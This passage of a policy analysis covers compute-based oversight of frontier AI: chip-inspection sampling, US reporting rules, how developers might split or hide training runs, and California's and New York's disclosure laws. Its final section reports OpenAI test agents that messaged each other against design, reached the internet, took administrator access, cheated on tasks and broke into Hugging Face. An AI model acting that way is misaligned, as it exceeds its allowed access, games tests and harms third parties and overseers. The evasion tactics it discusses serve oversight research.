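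One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP by an owner of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. An H100 can do about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run would occupy at least 314 chips for a year. A random chip has a 0.314% chance of being one of them. With f = 0.1 and Tm = 30, a participating chip has a 95% chance of holding a fingerprint, which brings the chance of success per inspection down to 0.298%. For p = 0.9, the inspectors need to examine about 63 chips every 30 days, or 771 a year. (The caption to his table mentions 30 days where one would expect the length of the run, but T = 365 reproduces the figures.)

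For a run of 10^26 FLOP and an owner with a million H100s, the figure is 763 a year. It barely changes because it depends on the share of the owner's chips that the run uses, and the size of the run and the number of chips have both grown about tenfold.

| Run to be caught | Chips owned | Inspections a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, from 2020) | 100,000 | 24,300 |
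| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 60 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 763 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 10,000,000 | 77,200 |

Based on these numbers, chip inspections look promising for regulating frontier training runs but not smaller ones. Catching a run the size of GPT-3 would require inspecting almost a quarter of the chips in a 100,000-chip stock every year.

Deterrence may not require a 90% chance of detection. In the earlier example of a $1.5 billion penalty and a $500 million gain, a one-in-three chance was enough. According to the formula, that would take about 136 inspections a year for the owner of 100,000 chips. This assumes that every fingerprint leads to a proven violation, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

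A developer can't escape detection by training on fewer chips for longer. Inspectors are then less likely to sample one of the run's chips in any one month, but they have more months to do so. In Shavit's calculations, this lowered the detection probability by less than 5%, even when the run lasted 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

The formula also assumes that chips work at their full theoretical speed, which they never do. At a more realistic 400 trillion operations a second, the run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would need 785 chips instead of 314, so about 308 inspections a year would be enough.

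A fingerprint taken before the run reaches H doesn't prove that the run went on to reach it, since the developer might have stopped there. The 90% therefore applies only to runs that reach at least 2H. To get the same assurance for runs of 10^26 FLOP, a government would have to set H at half that level and do about twice as many inspections.

Several companies could also evade detection by pooling their chips, so that each contributed only a small share. Inspectors could counter this by treating all the chips in the world as one stock. Shavit estimated that catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP would then take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

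### The American reporting rule

The United States took a much simpler approach and made developers report their own runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights and the training process, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous.

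The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The government could have used these reports to check the developers' reports, by questioning any company that had enough chips for a huge run but reported none. But the threshold for reporting a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 32,000 H100s would fall below that threshold and could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

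The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have to email the Bureau about any run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped doing such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that the survey would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

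The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau argued that it needed to know how many companies were building such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military suppliers to use. Under the Act, officials can issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, but the proposed rule relied on emails and written answers, with no routine inspections.

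The penalty was weak. Under the Act (govinfo), a person who wilfully fails to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, a federal regulation on eCFR, sets the same maximum. A fine of that size would not influence a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The threat of prison might well influence its executives, because they can't shift that penalty to shareholders, but prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was deliberate.

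The sanction also applied only to reporting, and the order did not set a safety standard for training. A developer that had done no red-team tests could say so and comply fully, and one whose model had failed them was free to carry on. Still, this was a reasonable first step, because the companies involved were few and had plenty of lawyers, and the government needed to learn about the industry before it could write sensible rules for it.

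The rule never got much further. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the rule through Executive Order 14148, as CounselStack records. In June 2026 he signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order's oversight of models as voluntary and short of formal licensing.

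### Dividing a run to stay below the threshold

Any reporting threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it. Banks have to report large cash transactions, so money launderers break them into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, examines the equivalent for training runs.

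A developer might evade the rule by training a model in stages, each small enough to escape the rule and starting from the previous stage's weights. It might divide the work among several cloud accounts or companies that train at the same time and exchange updates. Or it might disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation or the ordinary use of a finished model. Training in stages is the easiest of the three because the technical work hardly changes.

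The wording of a law can make it easier or harder to avoid a reporting threshold by splitting training into several runs. Executive Order 14110 applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which suggests that the operations from every stage of training should be added together. The rule proposed in 2024 applied to any "training run" above that figure. A developer that trained one model in four runs of 3 × 10^25 operations would have exceeded the order's threshold, but might have argued that it had nothing to report under the rule.

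The detection method proposed by Seferis and Fist relies on the cloud companies that rent out chips. They assume that

- fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run
- those companies can record how much computing each job uses, how fast it runs and how much data moves between machines, without looking at the customer's code or data
- they verify who their customers are
- they share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator
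- a developer wants its model within about 18 months.

The cloud company first sorts each job by its total compute, its speed and the rate at which its machines exchange data. It labels a job as training if it exceeds the thresholds for all three measures, as possible training if it exceeds one or two, and as harmless if it exceeds none. The suggested threshold for total compute at this stage is 10^24, a hundred times lower than the legal one, to catch the pieces of a divided run. The method then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs that follow each other, as well as those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the sum exceeds the legal threshold, or if the jobs together run fast enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, somebody investigates.

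Adding fake activity to a job doesn't help a developer much against this method, because the computing that training needs is still there. Splitting the work between sites doesn't help much either. Machines that train a model together normally exchange an amount of data comparable to the size of the whole model after every step. Researchers have cut this traffic about 500-fold, but only for small models, on four servers with eight chips each. Even a thousandfold reduction would leave a frontier run with a large, regular flow of data that a cloud company could notice. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end.

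Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", but they support this only with argument. They did not run the method on real or simulated records from cloud companies, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise, and there could be many. They want the speed threshold low enough that a developer staying below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold would be roughly 900 H100s running at full speed. Plenty of companies could need that many chips just to serve their customers. Seferis and Fist consider unnecessary inspections cheap because only a few companies can afford frontier training, but the method would flag many companies that have no plans to train frontier models.

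The assumption about cloud companies is also weaker than it looks, because some of the leading developers own their data centres or belong to companies that do. When Google trains a model on its own chips, for example, it is supposed to notice anything suspicious about its own training run. The method also adds up each customer's jobs, so it depends on reliable identity checks. If a developer rents chips through several subsidiaries, the cloud companies have to discover that the subsidiaries belong to the same developer.

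### What works already and what needs research

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough account of where these methods stood in mid-2025. The paper draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, and concludes that governments could eventually have six largely independent ways of checking how companies use large numbers of AI chips.

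| Method | How it could expose a violation | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chip keeps or signs a record of what it ran | Early versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the connections between chips | The traffic does not fit the work the developer declared | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | The chips use more power than the declared work requires | Needs research; imprecise |
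| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the violation | Ready; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews with staff | Employees' accounts conflict | Ready; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence services | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the violation | In use for other purposes; effectiveness uncertain |

So the only methods that were ready relied on people rather than technology. Fingerprints stored by the chip's own firmware belong in the first row. They would give the clearest view of what a chip did, but they depend on the security of a device that sits in the suspect's building. Such devices have a mixed security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of the relevant technologies.

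Engineers often can't repair a flaw in a chip once it has left the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore also consider separate devices, which a government could design purely for security and attach to existing chips. Such devices are less precise than monitoring built into the chip. A power meter can show that a data centre is doing more computation than its owner claims, but a small undeclared run could fall within the margin of error.

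Nvidia and other chip designers offer or have announced "confidential computing", which lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing what the other put in. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. A basic open-source tool also makes chips certify which code and data produced a model. Lennart Heim and colleagues, whose work Seferis and Fist build on, estimated in 2024 that adding the technology for this kind of proof to AI chips and servers would take two to four years.

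Much of the remaining research is on problems that were already open in 2023. Inspectors still need reliable ways to recognise forged data and code and to predict how much computing and power an honest run should use. They also need secure sites where both sides trust the equipment. Baker and colleagues reported that most of these problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices and announced a further $2–10 million in 2025, far less than the cost of training a single frontier model.

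Some of the difficulty comes from requiring a system that would work against a hostile state whose chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies all cooperate in the deception. A government regulating companies at home can usually trust the chipmaker, send in the police and protect employees who report violations. Methods that would be hopeless between the United States and China might therefore make domestic violations much more likely to be detected.

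Having six methods doesn't help if they all miss the same violation. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the task inspectors do worst, so the chance of catching it is roughly the inspectors' chance of success at that task.

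### Hidden chips and trade secrets

Hidden chips may well be the weakest point of chip monitoring, because the sampling formula covers only registered chips. At 400 trillion operations a second each, about 8,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. An owner of a million such chips could hide 0.8% of them and train a reportable model, and inspectors could examine every other chip without finding evidence of the run.

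When Shavit wrote, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places governments might never find. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. The longer governments wait to start a register of chips, the less complete it will be. But old chips matter less as new ones get faster and frontier runs get bigger, so a register that began today could still become useful after several years. Governments could also look for hidden data centres with satellite images, or through the companies that supply specialised equipment. A developer could hide a data centre underwater, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might reveal it.

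Even with a register of chips, governments would still have to decide which ones inspectors may check. Scientists use the same chips for climate models and other work unrelated to AI, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish such work from AI work on the chip itself. Until someone finds one, governments would have to exempt some chips from inspection and could be confident only about the rest.

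Developers worry that inspections would expose their secrets, because the transcript of a frontier run contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. Shavit proposes a small "trusted cluster" of computers that the inspectors control, with no connection to the outside world, in a building where the developer controls what leaves. The developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the real transcript into the cluster, which confirms that the hashes match, repeats the chosen pieces of training and reports to the inspectors only whether the developer passed.

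This protects the transcript fairly well, but the system is still more intrusive than its focus on giant runs suggests. Inspectors can't tell from a slice of weights whether it came from a giant run or a small experiment, so developers would have to keep transcripts for every run on a chip that inspectors might sample, including the many runs that no rule covers. A single checkpoint can take up terabytes. Shavit did not estimate the total overhead, but noted that developers would accept 1% much more easily than 20%.

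Some of the newer methods also create risks. A badly designed tap on a data centre's connections could easily be used for spying. Chips that run only with a licence would make cheating harder, but whoever issued the licences could shut down a company or, in an international system, another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. They and Shavit both limit monitoring to large numbers of data-centre chips, which excludes personal computers and most academic research.

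### What a compute threshold misses

Even perfect information about the size of training runs would miss much of what makes models dangerous. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

A compute threshold quickly goes out of date. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year as methods improve. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026. A government could lower its threshold to keep up, but catching a run of that size with 90% probability would then take about 20,600 inspections a year for the owner of a million H100s, instead of 763. More companies could also afford such a run, and a smaller share of them would be large,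 well-known companies that are easy to regulate.

Developers can also add abilities outside the original run by fine-tuning the finished model, which means training it a little more for a particular purpose, at a small fraction of the original cost. If the weights are public, anyone can do this, and researchers have shown that it can cheaply remove a model's safety training. Narrow models trained with very little compute can also be dangerous. Shavit's example is software that recognises targets for a terrorist's drone. Once someone trains a dangerous model illegally, others can run copies of it on ordinary hardware.

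Thresholds are still useful, though these are good reasons not to rely on them alone. The most capable models still come from companies with enormous numbers of chips, and new abilities tend to appear there first. Baker and colleagues accept that no government can keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to make sure that somebody understands the newest abilities, and can prepare for them, before they spread. On that view, compute is a sensible way to decide which developers deserve attention, and current laws in California, New York and the European Union use it in roughly that way, but it is a poor way to decide whether those developers have done anything wrong.

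To detect violations, an authority needs to know what happened during the training run. A verified transcript of the run would help a great deal with some rules. If the law banned certain data, inspectors could search for it in a sample of the training data. If the law required specific safety training, they could confirm that the developer had done it. If it required a test for dangerous abilities halfway through the run, they could repeat the test on a saved checkpoint and use the transcript to confirm that they had the right checkpoint.

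The result would show what the developer would have found by running the test, which is valuable, but not whether the developer ran it at the time or how its managers responded to the score. The result would also be only as good as the test. Baker and colleagues stress that existing tests for dangerous abilities are limited, and that turning a goal like "prevent harmful capabilities" into a measurable rule is a separate unsolved problem.

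Other safety measures hardly appear in a transcript, which would not show who could enter the server room or whether an employee had copied the weights onto a laptop. Baker and colleagues exclude a company's general cybersecurity from the rules their methods are sure to cover, although interviews and whistleblowers could help check it.

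## Disclosure laws in California and New York

California regulates frontier developers mainly through documents the developers write themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes, report on new models and tell the state about certain accidents. It does not provide for chip monitoring or routine inspections, so the state learns of most breaches only if the developer discloses them or someone else notices.

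### Who has to comply

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later stages of training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't escape the law by splitting one model's training into several smaller runs, as it might have under the federal rule proposed in 2024.

The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that passes the compute threshold still has to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could ignore these duties without risking a fine under SB 53.

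California doesn't require developers to register or to tell the state that a training run has begun. This would matter mainly for a company that trained a model and used it only internally, since well-known companies publicize their models. But the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies they cover.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model might do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

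### How the state would learn of a breach

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased weights, using outside assessors and managing the risks of internal use. Anyone can check whether the developer has published the framework and whether it covers all ten subjects.

The developer must also comply with its framework, and this is the part of SB 53 that can apply during a training run. If the developer commits in its framework to a test halfway through the run, skipping the test is a violation. But nobody outside the company would see that, and the developer decides what to commit to. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. An outsider who sees a company depart from its published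 framework may therefore have to wait a month to find out whether the company had already changed it.

A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A missing report is as easy to spot as a missing framework. An inaccurate summary is harder to detect, because researchers can test the released model but can't repeat the tests on earlier, unreleased versions.

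Developers may also redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These records would help an investigator who already suspected a violation.

A model used only within the company needs no release report. But every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* restates this requirement.

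The office can tell when a summary is missing, but it would struggle to tell when one omits unfavorable findings, because SB 53 doesn't give it power to inspect a developer or demand the evidence behind a summary. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a developer that made no assessment may have nothing to send, unless it committed to one in its own framework. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't check them either.

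Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
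- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. If dozens of people die, the state will hear about it anyway, although it may not connect the deaths with a model. Only deception can count before any harm occurs. To learn of it, the state depends almost entirely on the developer, which is the only party watching and also judges whether the risk was materially higher. The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly will have less to report.

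The definition proved narrow in practice. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said this "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The next month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described the company as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor such models for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information.

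SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, if they are large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. The evidence the state needs to detect a false statement is usually in the company's own records. The law also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so showing that a statement was false is not enough to prove a violation.

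### A million dollars per violation

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million each. Penalties of this size are probably enough to enforce duties that produce a public document. If a release report costs $200,000 to write and everyone will notice if it is missing, a developer loses money by not publishing it.

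The same penalty does little to deter a violation that saves a lot of money. To deter a developer from skipping the $20 million test in the earlier example, the attorney general would have to prove more than 20 separate violations, and the statute has no rule for counting them. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

So the penalty works best for the breaches that are easiest to see.

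Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". They could question a developer's engineers much more effectively than lawyers could on their own, but the office would still need a reason to open an investigation.

### Why California chose disclosure

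California's legislature had first passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of large models to meet safety and testing duties, be able to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance*, he was concerned that its broad scope and strict enforcement would hold back innovation and burden the state's AI companies as they competed globally.

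Newsom then set up a group of academics and policy experts to recommend an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), set out a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener adopted the phrase that July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release about his expansion of SB 53.

At that stage the bill still required developers to undergo an annual third-party audit of whether they were following their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The audits would have started later than the other duties, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but could probably comply by saying that it seldom uses them.

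Other changes in September 2025 also made violations harder to find or cheaper to commit. The committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) records that legislators

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm
- added the exemption for statements made in good faith
- made assessments of internal use confidential, when developers would previously have had to disclose them publicly.

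In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener has since said Newsom should have signed the original bill.

The fullest defence of SB 53's approach is *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that AI changes so quickly that a government acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and makes them disclose why they think the precautions work.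 Government bodies can then check these claims and write better rules later.

This is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, since nobody in 2025 could have written a list of tests that would still be adequate today. The weak point is checking compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", and expected enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

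The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and to get enough information about serious incidents, and they write that SB 53 should not be the last word. Several of them have a stake in the approach; Singer, for example, helped lead the 2025 report that proposed it. Their case depends on the evidence being reliable. If developers can leave out unfavorable results without anyone noticing, the state will learn from a sample biased in their favor and may write worse rules later as a result.

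Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Later that year, Newsom took a partial step in that direction by signing two laws on standards for independent AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

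### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its public report on the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said this was the first release it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, though it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable.

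The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the report with the framework. The framework called for special safeguards on models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Nolan (2026) reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group could make this allegation without inside information because OpenAI had published both documents.

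OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the report on the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

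Even on OpenAI's reading, outsiders couldn't determine whether the model had passed the autonomy threshold. The company relied on its own experts' opinion and on "proxy evaluations", which test something related to autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. That is suggestive, but a high rank doesn't show that a model passed a threshold OpenAI had never defined precisely.

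To win a case, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread its framework, or obtain the test results and show that the model was more autonomous than the company claimed. The good-faith exemption would not help OpenAI on the main charge, failing to follow the framework, because it covers only misleading statements. But a judge might well hesitate to punish a company over a sentence that can be read two ways.

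The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. There is no public sign that the complaint led to a case. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, and mentions no claim under SB 53.

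The attack revived the argument about the framework. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said in July that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The attack doesn't prove that his February complaint was right, because it involved different, newer models. Other experts argued that these models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had defined adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but conceded that the definition left room for dispute, since it refers to security flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this and said that it was reviewing the incident.

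Nolan's July 2026 article in *Fortune*, which reported these claims, called OpenAI's framework a voluntary commitment. OpenAI chose the wording, but California's SB 53 requires the company to follow it. Failing to halt development at the Critical level would therefore be a violation, if anyone could establish that a model had reached that level.

The episode offers some support for disclosure, since the Midas Project needed both a published framework and a published report to make its comparison. But it found a possible contradiction between two documents, and the same comparison would not have caught a developer that skipped a test and wrote a consistent report. Developers may also wrongly conclude that they should promise less, or in vaguer terms, because a company that had done so would have faced no complaint.

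### New York's RAISE Act

New York also started from a stricter bill. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original version would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

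The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two states require identical safety frameworks and release reports. They differ mainly in how they supervise developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
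| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general |

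New York's shorter deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's law, would give officials more time to respond to an emergency. It won't reveal more incidents, because both states define a critical safety incident in the same words. If the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold, a developer could argue that a similar attack would fall below New York's.

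New York's higher penalties for repeat violations, which eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* also reports, make only a modest difference. New York would have to prove eight violations for the fines to exceed the $20 million saved by skipping the test, compared with 21 in California.

Registration is a more useful change. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must give the Department of Financial Services its identity, contact details and, if privately held, information about its owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. That is trivial for a company this large, but the department will at least have a list of the companies it is supposed to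 supervise.

Large developers will also share the cost of administering these filings, which gives the office funding that doesn't depend on yearly budget negotiations. According to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025), state officials said in December 2025 that the office would evaluate large developers, monitor compliance and publish annual reports. They chose the Department of Financial Services partly for its experience regulating complex, high-risk industries.

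That experience may prove the most important difference between the two states. Bank supervisors are used to examining institutions that are reluctant to show them everything, while California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for disasters. The New York office can also write rules, and might use that power to ask for more detail than the bare summaries California receives. But its staff will need to understand training runs as well as bank examiners understand loans, and the office will have to compete with the companies it supervises to hire people with that expertise.

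## The attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. An agent is a copy of a model that works on a computer without step-by-step instructions. These agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. SB 53 had been in force for six months, but California appears to have learned who was responsible from OpenAI's public announcement. The state then tried to find out how often similar incidents had happened, and it sued in November.

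Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat on the test.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

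| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of an internal server and set off a security alert | On-call staff at OpenAI, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails, and OpenAI finds that agents had administrator access | OpenAI's security staff |
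| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents get back onto the internet | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops an AI agent |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not whose agents were involved |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents at work in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
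| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | Everyone, including California |

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong at least three times before the attack, but nobody connected these observations. The leaders who handled the July server failure didn't realise that agents were sending each other messages, although one team had seen this in late May and the on-call staff had seen it on 27 June. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some of these early signals. It also had software that flags suspicious plans in a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

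Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face published its post. The technical report suggests that both accounts are partly true. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert of 19 July, but that was three days after Hugging Face's post, and the alert concerned a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It connected the two intrusions only on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

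Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI without OpenAI's help. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder. It had also found the address of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation.

### Outside investigators and later disclosures

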